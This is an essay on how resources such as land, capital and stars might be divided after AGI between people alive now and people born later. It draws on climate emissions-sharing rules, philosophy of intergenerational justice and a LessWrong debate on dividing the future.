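# Dividing Durable Resources After AGI Between People Alive Now and People Born Later

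## What would be divided, and what the emissions debate can teach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that, together with robotics, can do nearly all the work that people do. If it arrives, most income may come from owning things rather than from work, and whoever owns those things at the start could keep the advantage for a very long time. People born later will start out owning nothing, and a job may bring them only a tiny part of what owners receive. How to divide resources between them and the people alive when AGI arrives is a new question, and few rules have been worked out for it. The older debate about how countries should share the greenhouse gas that the world can still emit offers three rules.

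The transition is the period in which AGI replaces human labour as the main source of output. A settlement is an agreed and enforced rule for who holds which resources after the transition. Present people are everyone alive when the settlement takes effect, and people born later are everyone who comes into existence afterwards, including digital minds if they count as persons. Durable resources are those that yield benefits for a very long time or can be stored for later use, such as land, energy sources, capital and matter in space.

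### Why owning would matter more than working

In today's economy, a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone soon has machines standing idle, so the return on machines falls and the value of each worker rises. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that this is why owners' share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can do the work themselves, extra machines remain useful however many there are, and the owners' share climbs towards 100 percent.

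Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same result with a formal model. Let Q be the economy's total computing power, and let H be the computing power needed to replicate everything people do at work. Before AGI, people and computers each limit what the other can produce. After it, in the simplest version of the model, their contributions merely add up:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Y is output and A is the output that one unit of computing yields. Workers' share of income is H / (Q + H). The number of people and their skills limit H, while Q keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero. Restrepo counts a person as 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so ten billion people amount to at most 10^28. The world's computers now perform about 10^21, so the fall has yet to happen. But Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54, at which workers would receive about one part in 10^26 of all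 income.

In this model, workers can still earn up to what it would cost to have a computer do the same job, and Restrepo expects that amount to exceed pre-AGI wages on average. Trammell and Ho (2026) are more pessimistic in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They write that if AGI takes many people's jobs, those with little saved at the transition could not support themselves afterwards. The disagreement is over whether people without holdings would be poor or only much poorer than the owners. Even on Restrepo's account, people born later who live on wages could buy less and less of anything in fixed supply, such as land, because their wages would have stopped growing while owners' incomes kept multiplying.

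At present, young people save part of their wages and own capital by old age, and that capital raises the wages of the next generation. Trammell expects this cycle to fail under full automation. What a new generation owned would then depend on how much wealth their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its capital could almost never earn it back. The essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone will earn the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth will stay roughly where it started. Trammell thinks wealth would become more unequal, since the rich save more and have access to better investments. In either case, someone who starts with no capital would earn no return.

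*Dos Capital*, a commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, spells out several of the assumptions that all this depends on. Private property claims must survive indefinitely and at any scale, and states must redistribute little. A settlement that set something aside for people born later would deliberately violate the second assumption.

### What there is to divide

Some durable resources yield something every year without being used up. Land is the clearest example, and a star, which shines for billions of years, is effectively permanent for human purposes. Capital provides a lasting income only if its owner keeps replacing it, because most equipment wears out within a decade or two. Other resources, such as fuel, are used up, so dividing them also raises the question of how fast anyone may use them.

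It also matters whether people can make more of something, as they can with machines but not with land or natural resources. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive no more than about 5 percent of world income today. He expects that share to stay low for a long time, then approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. A settlement that covered only land and raw materials would therefore leave out most income at first but, if that happens, eventually cover nearly all of it.

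The largest resources to divide would be in space. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that almost everything anyone will ever use lies beyond the solar system. The essay explicitly leaves open whether people should divide space resources equally and, if so, what that would mean for future generations. It suggests that the default outcome will probably be "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to arrive keeps the resources indefinitely.

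*Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China manage the arrival of AGI together. The group moved its material on dividing up galaxies, including the type of auction to use, into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. A critic replied in *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* that the epilogue's approach would turn one decade's wealth distribution into permanent property rights over the cosmos.

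Existing law does not provide for such rights. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" and forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body. GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* notes that the treaty leaves unclear whether anyone can own material extracted there. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that China and Russia have declined to join, state that extraction is not in itself appropriation. The Stimson Center objects that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, which are hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording. Permanent ownership of a star would go further than extraction and would need a new rule.

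### The emissions budget and three ways to share it

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so the warming it causes depends mostly on the total people have ever emitted. *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, by Raupach, Davis and colleagues, starts from the fact that any limit on warming implies a limit on that total. The emissions budget is the amount of greenhouse gas the world can still emit while keeping warming under a chosen limit. Every tonne one country emits leaves a tonne less for the others, and governments and researchers have argued for decades about how to divide what remains.

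Three rules have shaped much of the emissions debate. Grandfathering gives larger future shares to those who already hold or use more. Equal per-capita shares give every counted person the same amount. A convergence schedule moves shares from existing holdings to equal per-capita shares by a set date.

A country with 20 percent of the world's emissions and 5 percent of its people would receive 20 percent of the budget under grandfathering and 5 percent under equal per-capita shares. A convergence schedule starts the country at its present level and lowers its allowance each year, so its total falls in between. In the version the Climate Action Network (2021) describes, every country's allowance per person reaches the same level by 2050. Raupach and colleagues treat grandfathering and equal shares as ends of a spectrum and judge a blend to be the most viable option.

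### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Dividing emissions and dividing durable resources after AGI both involve a limited total, a group already drawing on it, and latecomers who find most of it already claimed. According to Climate Action Network figures for 2020, emissions were around 9 tonnes a head in the industrialised countries and 3 to 5 tonnes elsewhere. The industrialised countries built their economies on fossil fuels before anyone had set a limit, much as today's owners bought their land and company shares before anyone had agreed how to divide the proceeds of AGI. The latecomers in the climate case are mainly poor countries that have yet to industrialise. After AGI they would include everyone born once the settlement was in force.

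Despite that last similarity, there is a large difference between poor countries and people born later. Poor countries can send delegations to climate talks, which people who do not yet exist cannot do. Climate policy protects future people through the size of the emissions budget, since a strict cap leaves them a cooler planet whichever countries do the emitting. Negotiators then divide that budget among parties that already exist. Some versions of the per-capita rule use population forecasts, running as far as 2100, which give a larger quota to a country that expects to grow. But future people rarely appear as claimants in their own right.

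No such cap protects people born later when the resource is land or stars. They receive only what the division leaves or sets aside for them. Negotiators could adopt any of the three climate rules unchanged and fully comply with it while dividing everything among people alive now. To be useful here, each rule needs an added clause that specifies who counts and from when.

Emission rights also differ from durable resources in how long they last. A country uses up an emission right by exercising it, and once the world has used up the carbon budget or stopped emitting, there is nothing left to divide. An unfair allocation of emissions therefore operates for some decades, whereas title to land or a star can benefit its holder forever, and an early mistake in allocating it can last as long. But that mistake could at least be corrected in principle. A later generation could reassign a star if the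 settlement allowed it and the holder could not prevent it, whereas nobody can hand back a tonne of carbon already emitted.

Climate shares also go mostly to states. Raupach and colleagues divide the global quota into regional and national ones, and a government can spread its quota over its citizens and their children as it likes. The state outlives its members, so a newborn has at least an indirect stake. If a settlement gave land or capital to individuals, a newborn would have no such stake, and the child's prospects would depend on the parents' holdings and generosity. States could hold the shares after AGI too, but each country would still have to decide what people born later receive.

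Finally, technology can enlarge the resources available after AGI far more than it can enlarge the carbon budget. Cleaner technology lets people do more with each tonne of emissions, and removing carbon from the air can stretch the budget somewhat, but the chosen temperature limit still constrains the total. After AGI, machines could build more machines, and Forethought describes a billionfold gain from moving beyond the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output. A person born later with a small fraction of a vast total might be richer than anyone alive now, which weakens the case for treating the division as a contest over scarce resources. It also means that the choice of rule can affect the size of the total, since, as Trammell argues, taxing capital discourages the saving on which growth would depend. Taxing land does not shrink the supply of land, because the acreage stays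 the same whoever receives the rent.

### A small example

Suppose a resource consists of 1,000 permanent shares, each yielding one unit of income a year. 100 people are alive when the settlement takes effect. Others are born later, and nobody dies.

| Group | People | Arrive | Shares each before the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | Present at the start | 82 |
| Other present people | 90 | Present at the start | 2 |
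| First group born later | 100 | Year 30 | 0 |
| Second group born later | 200 | Year 60 | 0 |

The population thus doubles in year 30 and again in year 60, to 400, while the number of shares stays at 1,000. The owners are a tenth of the present people and hold 82 percent of the resource. The real distribution of wealth is similarly lopsided. Lovre's *If stars were given out today* allots the stars according to present net worth, using figures from UBS. People worth more than $100,000, about 18 percent of the population, would receive 87 percent of the stars. If only the Milky Way were divided, a person worth over a million dollars would get 400 stars on average, and a person worth less than $10,000 would get about a sixth of one.

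The example leaves out wages, which doesn't matter if labour's share of income falls towards zero. It also leaves out growth, so it fits land or starlight better than machines. It assumes that nobody dies, which rules out inheritance. That assumption is less far-fetched than it looks, since *Introducing Plan A* says ageing will probably be overcome by 2100. If people did die, some of those born later would inherit shares, but most of these heirs would be the ten owners' children.

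Under grandfathering, each owner receives 82 units a year, each of the other 90 people alive now receives 2, and everyone born in year 30 or year 60 receives nothing. If the people alive now share equally instead, each of the 100 starts with 10.

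## Whether people not yet born have a claim

In that example, both divisions leave nothing for the 300 people born in years 30 and 60. This is an injustice to them only if they had a claim to some of the shares. A claim is an entitlement that puts someone else under a duty, as a lender's claim to repayment obliges the borrower to pay. According to Meyer's *Intergenerational Justice* (2003), justice applies between generations if future people can hold legitimate claims or rights against present people, who then have matching duties. Without such claims, leaving something for people born later might still be generous, but present people would wrong nobody by keeping everything.

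### The case against any claim

The case rests on three premises:

1. Only people who exist can hold claims.
2. Which people will exist depends partly on the settlement.
3. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

It follows that a settlement does not wrong a person born with nothing if that person's life is worth living and a different settlement would have prevented their birth.

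The idea that only existing people hold claims comes from the view that rights protect choices, which implies that only someone who can make choices now has rights now. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne 2009) contrasts this with the view that rights protect interests. On the second view, a person who will definitely exist later may already have rights, because present acts can affect that person's interests. Libertarians have traditionally held the first view, which excludes young children as well as future people.

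Derek Parfit's non-identity problem arises here because the settlement affects who will exist. Each person comes from one egg and one sperm, and even a split-second delay in conception would very probably have produced somebody else. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, notes that any action that significantly affects the long run will change who is born. A settlement after AGI would change this quickly, since it would affect where people lived, whom they met and how many children they could afford.

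The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's best-known case, in which a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries than they would have with conservation, and then much worse. But if the community had conserved, different people would have been conceived, and those who suffer from the shortage would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, the community has made none of them worse off. Most philosophers still think it acted wrongly, but it is hard to explain why.

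### A child born in year 50

Suppose a settlement gives every star, acre and machine to people alive at the time, and a child is born 50 years later. If only existing people can hold claims, the settlement violated no claim of the child's when it took effect. But from year 50 the child exists, and enforcing the settlement means keeping the child off land that others own. Even if rights protect only choices, the child will be able to object once old enough to choose. Steiner and Vallentyne point out that this view of rights recognises duties between generations whose lives overlap. If ageing has been overcome, as *Introducing Plan A* expects, many of the original owners will still be alive to owe the child those duties.

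The premise protects present people better when they use a resource up than when they preserve it. If they burn a store of fuel before the child's birth, nothing remains for the child to claim, but a star that is still shining could have a new owner at any time.

The non-identity premise fits this child well, because after 50 years almost every conception would have depended on the settlement. But it doesn't cover a child already conceived when the settlement took effect, who would be born either way. David Heyd accepts that acts like depletion do not wrong the people they bring into existence, but he allows for such cases. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, whose existence never depended on the glass.

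The premise also applies only to acts before conception. Once the year-50 child is born, giving it a share cannot change who it is, so refusing leaves that same child poorer than it could have been. The owners might answer that people who keep their own property harm nobody. That answer assumes they have a right to keep all of it from latecomers, which the non-identity problem does not establish.

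David Boonin is among those who defend the remaining premise, that nobody is wronged without being made worse off. He argues that choices like depletion are not wrong if the resulting lives are worth living. He suggests that people think otherwise because a low quality of life usually does mean that someone has been made worse off, and they carry that assumption over to cases where nobody has been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have read Parfit keep in mind the distinction between having a low quality of life and being made worse off, and still judge depletion to be wrong.

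James Woodward offers a counterexample to the premise. An airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated Smith's rights. Similarly, a settlement might violate the year-50 child's right to a share even though the child owes its existence to the settlement.

Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive a right not to be born into bad conditions. Surgeons similarly presume consent when they operate on an unconscious patient who urgently needs surgery. The waiver is less convincing if the complaint is exploitation, meaning that existing people treat future people unfairly for their own gain. A settlement in which present people took everything would be an obvious candidate for exploitation. Another problem with such a right is that the blame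 may fall on the wrong people. If being born without a share violates a child's rights, parents without property might seem to wrong their child by having it, although they had no say in the settlement.

Other philosophers count a person as harmed if their life falls below some normal threshold, even when no better life was possible for them. This view would protect the child from destitution but might not give the child any share of the stars. If Restrepo is right that wages will be higher than before AGI, a person could own nothing and still live above the threshold.

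Many philosophers instead drop the requirement that a wrong must be bad for someone in particular. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, whoever those people are. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that at least 10^16 people could yet live if the Earth supported a billion people for another billion years. On this view, their interests would dominate almost any decision. But the year-50 child would have no claim of its own, because its wellbeing would count only as part of the total. The theory also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Under this theory, the best use of the 1,000 shares could be to keep creating people until each had just enough to make life worthwhile.

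### Claims that begin at birth, and claims that begin before it

Steiner and Vallentyne imagine someone setting a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. If only existing people have rights, the victim has none today. But the victim will have a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off, and the person who set it seems responsible for the death. Axel Gosseries, a philosopher who works on justice between generations, has developed the general idea that a duty can exist now even if the matching right doesn't exist until later.

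If that is correct, the people drafting a settlement must consider what the year-50 child will be entitled to at birth and avoid making it impossible to provide. They could leave some resources unallocated, or grant titles that shrink as more people are born. But the bomb case does not establish what the child is entitled to, because it relies on a right everyone accepts, the right not to be killed, while the right to a share of land or starlight is disputed. It also does not solve the non-identity problem, since the victim would have existed without the bomb.

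In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people have claims before they are born. Suppose present people ignore climate change to enjoy trivial benefits, but a generation living a century from now solves the problem, so people living in two thousand years avoid the worst effects. Floris thinks present people still wronged those later people by disregarding their claims when making the decision. If rights begin only at birth, either the decision wronged no one when it was made, or it becomes a wrong later, depending on events the deciders did not control. Floris finds both answers unacceptable. A critic could accept that the decision wronged no one when it was made but call it reckless, like running a red light on an empty road.

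Floris proposes that future people already have moral status as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. The dead do not exist either, yet the living can respect a dead person's wishes because they were that person's wishes. In the same way, present people can recognise that someone who will probably exist limits what they may do now. On the non-identity problem, Floris follows Rahul Kumar, who argues that people can have a duty to someone even if there is no fact yet about which individual that will be. On this view, present people would owe something to whoever is born in year 50.

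Parfit doubted a related argument, that a couple's choice was wrong because it was worse for "the child produced by the couple", whichever child that turns out to be. He saw no familiar moral principle that led from this description to that conclusion. Kumar and Floris can answer him because they locate the wrong in a lack of respect, so they do not need to show that anyone is worse off. Their answer will satisfy only those who already accept that people can be wronged without being harmed.

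Floris thinks expected persons have weaker rights than people alive now. The chance to educate a poor community is valuable only because educating it is valuable, so the education matters more than the chance. Likewise, Floris argues, being an expected person matters only because being a person does, so it confers a lower status. Even so, protecting future people from severe climate damage outweighs trivial benefits for present people. But if the same money could feed present people who lack basic nutrition, and the two interests were equally weighty, present people would come first.

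In the example, giving an owner an 82nd share would do far less good than giving the year-50 child a first one, so the child's claim should take priority over the owner's. A living person in equally serious need would have a stronger claim than the child. A settlement based on this reasoning would first meet the urgent needs of people alive now, then set something aside for people born later, and only then add to anyone's large holdings. Floris's account does not specify how much to set aside.

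It also has difficulty with permanent arrangements. Floris accepts that the child will have full and equal status once it exists. A settlement that gave the child's interests less weight at the start would still be in force in year 50, when those interests deserved full weight, and the owners would need a new justification for it. It is also hard to see why the claims of 100 people who are practically certain to be born in year 30 should count for less, except that they have not been born yet. Floris denies that the argument relies on timing alone.

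### "Enough and as good"

The 17th-century philosopher John Locke held that people may take unowned things for themselves as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Steiner and Vallentyne extend this condition to people born later, assuming for the sake of argument that such people have rights. They think everyone has some kind of equal claim to the opportunity to use the land and the stars, since nobody made them. They think leaving others a decent minimum is not enough, because if resources could give everyone a wonderful life, a person who devastated those resources and left others only a decent life would have taken too much.

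In one example, ten people divide natural resources worth 90 units, taking 9 each. When 20 more people arrive, the fair share falls to 3, and the original ten must give up the excess or pay compensation. If 100 present people divided 1,000 shares, each could hold 10 at first, 5 after year 30 and 2.5 after year 60 as more people arrived. Present people could take everything provisionally, but a settlement that followed this rule could not grant anyone a fixed amount forever.

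That calculation applies to people who appear without anyone having chosen to create them. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that people who deliberately have a child must provide the child's share themselves. Suppose two people hold 30 units each and one of them intentionally has a child. The child is also entitled to 30 units, and the parent must provide all of them, while the other person keeps 30. Other people have to contribute only if the parents cannot provide the share, or refuse and cannot be made to. In the example, where nobody dies, a couple who held 10 shares each and had two children would have to give up everything they had. The year-50 child would therefore have a strong claim, but perhaps only against its parents, and the people with the largest holdings might owe it nothing.

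The condition may also cover too little. Its narrowest version applies only to natural resources and abandoned things. Trammell expects natural resources to bring in only a small share of income for a long time, so the child would at first have no claim on most of what robots earned. This version also places no limit on gifts, so the owners could give all their machines to their own children. A broader version that includes manufactured things would tax gifts that gave some people a better start than others.

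People alive now might argue that they are leaving something more valuable than land, namely AGI. Steiner and Vallentyne accept this kind of compensation, and speculate that people today, who use more than their share of natural resources, may make up for it through the knowledge and technology they pass on. But they have in mind things that everyone can use. AGI owned by a few companies would count only to the extent that people without holdings benefited from it.

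Gosseries disagrees with Steiner and Vallentyne about losses that nobody caused. Suppose two people live one after the other on a naturally cooling planet with 100 units of oil, and the later person would need all the oil to be fully compensated for the cold. Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that the earlier person must leave all of it. On Gosseries's reading of Locke, the earlier person may burn half because they did not cause the cooling. The same choice would arise in a settlement after AGI over any resource that naturally lost value before later people were born.

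All these calculations require a known and finite number of people. If the population grew without limit, an equal share of a fixed resource would shrink towards zero. Steiner and Vallentyne also set aside the non-identity problem, the argument that people born later have no claim. They work out only what those people could claim if they have any claim.

### Rawls and the duty to save

John Rawls proposed a more limited duty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under his just savings principle, each generation must invest some of its wealth for later ones until society is prosperous enough to have fully just institutions and give people's liberties their fair value. Rawls denied that justice requires saving merely to make later generations richer. Steiner and Vallentyne reject even this duty because it requires poorer people to make sacrifices for richer people who come after them.

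If AGI makes society very rich, the duty to save may soon end. The principle is also mainly about how much a generation passes on, and much less about who receives it. In the example, all 1,000 shares survive to year 60, so present people have preserved everything, yet 300 people own none of it. Rawls had separate principles for inequality among people alive at the same time, and the year-50 child would have to rely on those. But the principle also refers to liberty. If a few families owned most of the world and could use their wealth to control its politics, just institutions would not be secure, so a settlement would have to prevent that whatever the average income.

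### Hubinger and Kosoy on dividing the future

In *evhub's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered the question for a world in which the arrival of superintelligent AI goes well. Hubinger wrote that people in that situation should simply ask a superintelligence that shares their values. But the division people expect affects how they behave beforehand, so Hubinger compared four options.

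| Who would receive resources | What people would have reason to do beforehand | Hubinger's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who already control resources such as AIs, in proportion to what they control | Gain control of AIs instead of making them safe | Disastrous if the owners use the resources badly |
| Everyone alive, equally | Spread their ideals and create more people who share them | Gives present people power over later ones |
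| Whoever would use them to do the most good, as judged by an AI with no bias towards present people | Nothing in particular | Present people may not agree to it |
| People who did good beforehand, in proportion to its value | Do good | Past benefactors may not go on doing good |

Hubinger thought some mixture of the last two was probably the best of these. The objection to equal division was that it "cements current people as oligarchs over future people" and could lock in their values, creating a "tyranny of the present". In February 2024 Hubinger added that keeping capitalism after such a transition would be clearly catastrophic. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, and thought that giving everyone alive in 2023 an equal share of other galaxies, then letting them trade, might achieve a fifth or a tenth of what the best approach could. That would be a large loss but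 not clearly a catastrophe. The estimate is of the total good achieved, which could be considerable even if many people born later owned nothing.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, defended equal division among the living in reply to Hubinger's original post. Kosoy thought a tyranny of the present made perfect sense, because present people have every reason to pursue what they value. Kosoy argued that utilitarians who want to provide for later people should do so from their own shares, and that if they demand that others contribute, they are refusing to cooperate and give others reason to do the same. Kosoy also doubted that anyone would have time to create large numbers of like-minded people before the division, and thought present people could agree not to compete in that way.

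The counterargument in the thread was based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. People who did not know whether they would be born early or late would not give everything to those born early, even if they cared only about themselves.

Kosoy replied that rejecting utilitarianism is different from caring about nobody else, but declined to reason from behind the veil of ignorance. In Kosoy's view, it can be rational to help someone who would use similar reasoning to decide whether to help you if your positions were reversed. But people born later may differ systematically from people alive now, for instance because they have been modified, and it may be very unlikely that a present person could have been one of them. The two groups would then have no symmetrical bargain to make. Kosoy added that if there were a sound argument for giving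 later people more weight, a superintelligent AI acting for Kosoy would understand it and act on it, so no advance commitment was needed.

Rawls met a similar problem. If everyone behind the veil of ignorance belongs to the same generation, they lose nothing by agreeing not to save, whatever their ancestors did. Rawls therefore assumed that they cared about their descendants. Kosoy's objection is a good one against deriving a duty to later people from self-interest alone. It has less force against Steiner and Vallentyne, who never appeal to a bargain. They would ask why the living own the stars, and the advice that utilitarians should give from their own shares assumes that ownership. If the matter were left to a superintelligence, each AI in Kosoy's proposal would act for someone who already had a share. The year-50 child would have no AI in the discussion and would depend on what the owners'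 AIs decided.

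## Grandfathering: shares in proportion to existing holdings

Under grandfathering, people would own the economy after AGI in proportion to what they owned when AGI arrived. This will happen if nobody agrees on a settlement, or if a settlement merely confirms existing titles. Grandfathering is the only one of the three climate rules that could take effect without anyone choosing it. Governments have often used it, but few philosophers have defended it.

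Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, separates versions of the rule by strength. In the strong version, past use alone fixes future shares. If a person holds h out of a total of H, and there are R units to divide, that person receives

R × h/H

A weak version uses past use only to break ties. In the moderate version, which Knight defends, past use always counts as a reason for a larger share, but other reasons, such as need, can outweigh it. One simple moderate formula gives existing holdings a weight w and divides the rest equally among the N people counted:

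R × [w × h/H + (1 − w)/N]

In the example of 1,000 shares, an owner keeps 82 shares under the strong rule, and each other present person keeps 2. With w set at one half, an owner gets 46 and each of the others gets 6. Neither formula gives anything to people born later, because N counts only people alive at the start.

### Kyoto and the European carbon market

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries as percentages of what they had emitted in 1990. Most had to come down to 92 percent of that level, while Australia could rise to 108 percent and Iceland to 110. Two countries with the same percentage therefore kept the same proportional gap they had in 1990. Poor countries had no limits, which is one reason Knight classifies Kyoto as moderate grandfathering.

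The European Union's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of the permits from 2005 to 2007 and at least 90 percent from 2008 to 2012. They mostly allocated these permits according to past emissions.

Free permits were supposed to soften the cost of adjusting for power firms, but the firms passed most of that cost on to customers. A firm that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it adds the permit's market price to the price of electricity even if it paid nothing for the permit. Suppose a power station with free permits emits one tonne per megawatt-hour and permits trade at €20 a tonne. If the price of electricity rises by €20 per megawatt-hour, the whole increase is extra profit. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits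 in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch firms passed on 60 to 100 percent of carbon costs. In a 2008 study for the conservation group WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon forecast that power firms in five European countries would make windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion by 2012. From 2013 the EU made most power firms buy their permits at auction.

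Customers paid higher prices because permits were scarce, and shareholders in polluting firms collected the money. A settlement that handed out stars according to net worth would work in much the same way, creating very valuable new property rights and giving most of them to people who had lost nothing.

### Title from early use

Many people defend grandfathering only as a compromise worth making to get an agreement, because heavy emitters might otherwise refuse to sign. The philosopher Luc Bovens compares this to concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent bloodshed but are not fair. If the owners of AI could block any settlement they disliked, the same argument would apply to them, and it would show that others should accept the settlement without showing that it was fair.

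Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, tries to show that heavy users have a moral claim as well. The argument begins with unowned, unproductive land. Some people fence off plots and work them. They take no more than they can put to good use, and nobody else is worse off, so they meet Locke's condition of leaving enough and as good for others. Some take large plots, some take small ones, and some prefer to work for wages. Once further fencing would harm others, the community stops it. Those who have plots keep them, and anyone else who wants one must buy it. If this is a fair way to divide land unequally, Bovens asks, why would it be unfair for early industrial countries to have larger rights to emit?

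Unlike land, the atmosphere can't be fenced off. Bovens responds with the example of a lake, where fishers who have invested in boats can hold catch quotas instead of stretches of water. Another difference is that the world noticed the danger of emissions only long after they had begun to harm others. Bovens would still give some weight to investments made before the world noticed, and would hold countries responsible for the growth in their emissions afterwards. When fish stocks run low, the EU takes account of how much each national economy depends on fishing, rather than giving every citizen an equal share of the catch.

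Bovens thinks shares should depend on need and equality as well as early use. If Americans had emitted a hundred times as much per head as Indians when emissions were still harmless, fixing that ratio forever would border on "moral madness". Bovens also accepts that future generations can complain that they never had a chance to take any land. Locke's conditions still apply, though less strictly, after someone has acquired a resource.

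Bovens illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people own wells in a desert, and all but one of the wells run dry. If the last well survived by luck, its owner may not charge whatever desperate neighbours will pay. Nozick suggests that the answer may be different if the well survived because its owner looked after it and the others neglected theirs. But an heir who did none of that work cannot take credit for it. As Bovens puts it, "Good stewardship wears off fast as we pass down the generations." On this argument, emission rights begin unequal and gradually converge.

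Knight objects that the right to take things from a commons is attractive only because everyone has it. People born after the commons has closed do not have it, since nothing is left to take, and what they own depends on what they happen to inherit. This objection is serious in the climate debate, and it is close to decisive against a settlement after AGI that divides everything at the start, because a child born in year 50 would be in the same position.

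The philosopher Rudolf Schuessler compares the atmosphere to a cake. Someone who quickly eats a fair share while others only nibble does not earn a larger piece of what remains. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, accepts this objection to Bovens but thinks the cake is the wrong comparison. Oil was of little use until people invented engines and drilling equipment. On Kamminga's view, Western societies created the resource, so they have a stronger claim to go on using it than those who arrived later.

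The builders of AGI could make a similar argument, which is somewhat plausible for machines and software. But Kamminga credits a society's culture and institutions, not shareholders. A child born into that society could claim the same heritage as an adult who bought stock in an AI company the year before AGI. The argument is also awkward when applied to space, because if a star becomes a resource only once somebody can use it, those who launch the first probes could claim to have created the resources of every star they reach.

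### The cost of adjusting

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, defends grandfathering as a way to reduce the harm of emissions cuts, without giving anyone credit for having been first. In the paper's example, two equally rich people, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must together come down to 10. Equal shares would make High cut 5 tonnes and Low none. Knight suggests giving High 6 tonnes and Low 4, so that High cuts 4 and Low cuts 1. High may live where there are no trains and need a car to get to work, and a sudden cut to 5 tonnes would do more harm than having both people cut.

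Knight claims that heavy emitters must cut more to reach any given level of emissions, not that each tonne cut hurts them more. Knight thinks the second claim is probably false, because heavy emitters can usually still make some cheap cuts. It would also go beyond grandfathering, since it would justify giving them an even larger share of the total than they had before.

Australia and Germany closely resemble High and Low. In 2009 they had similar incomes per head, but Australians emitted 18.2 tonnes per person and Germans 9. A common limit of 6 tonnes per person would have required Australians to cut their emissions by 67 percent and Germans by 33 percent. Knight instead proposes something like 8 tonnes for Australians and 4 for Germans.

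Poor people have a stronger claim than either. If High shares ten tonnes with a person called Poor, Knight suggests that High might get 4 and Poor 6. If Low shares them with Poor, Low might get 3 and Poor 7. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little the rich gain from the argument. High gets one tonne more than Low because of past emissions, but still gets less than Poor.

### Objections and replies

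Simon Caney, one of the best-known critics of grandfathering, objects that it ignores need, and so would keep poor countries poor, and that it rewards people for the behaviour that caused the problem (quoted in Kamminga). Darrel Moellendorf objects that it entrenches high emitters' entitlements simply because they have been high emitters. Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser also reject it, and argue that priority for the worst off supports larger emission rights for people in developing countries.

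These objections are very strong against the version in which past use alone decides the shares. Knight accepts that basic needs come first and that poor countries should get whatever emissions their development requires, so past use matters mainly among the rich. Knight also has an answer to Moellendorf, because past use matters in this argument only as a sign of how much harm a cut would do. To the objection that grandfathering rewards polluters, Knight replies that High needs more emissions than Low to reach the same standard of living, so the extra emissions are not a reward if they leave High no better off than Low.

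The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that when women gain fair access to jobs, men cannot demand compensation for losing privileges they should never have had. Knight agrees that women owe men nothing, but thinks that men who lose more could fairly contribute less to putting things right than men who lose little. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the rule again, to a way of sharing a burden among people who have all had too much.

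After AGI, Caney's second objection would be much weaker, because owning a house or an index fund doesn't harm others the way emitting carbon does. His first objection would be just as strong, because a newborn without assets would be like a country that had not yet industrialised when the permits ran out.

### Owners who would stay rich after a large cut

Knight's defence depends on what people lose when their share falls, and large owners would lose very little. In the example, an owner who gave up half of their 82 shares would still have 41, about twenty times as many as most of the people around them. High needs a car to get to work, but few people have a similar need for a second billion dollars. The very rich also reinvest much of their income, so a large cut could leave their daily lives unchanged.

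Growth weakens the defence further. Total emissions have to shrink, so giving more to one country means cutting another, whereas capital would grow after AGI. If it doubled every year, there would be 1,024 times as much after ten years, and letting every owner keep the full value of their original holdings would take less than 0.1 percent of the total. Concern about the cost of adjusting could justify exempting those holdings from division, but it would give owners no special claim to the rest. Land does not multiply, so exempting existing holdings of land would take a larger share of the total.

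Workers would have the hardest adjustment to make, because labour receives most of the world's income today and AGI might take nearly all of that away. Continuing property rights protects people's holdings but not their wages. A settlement that protected people's existing positions would count both, and would give a large part of the new capital to people who had lived by working. If Knight's argument supports anything here, it supports compensation for lost wages and protection for people who live on modest savings, such as pensioners.

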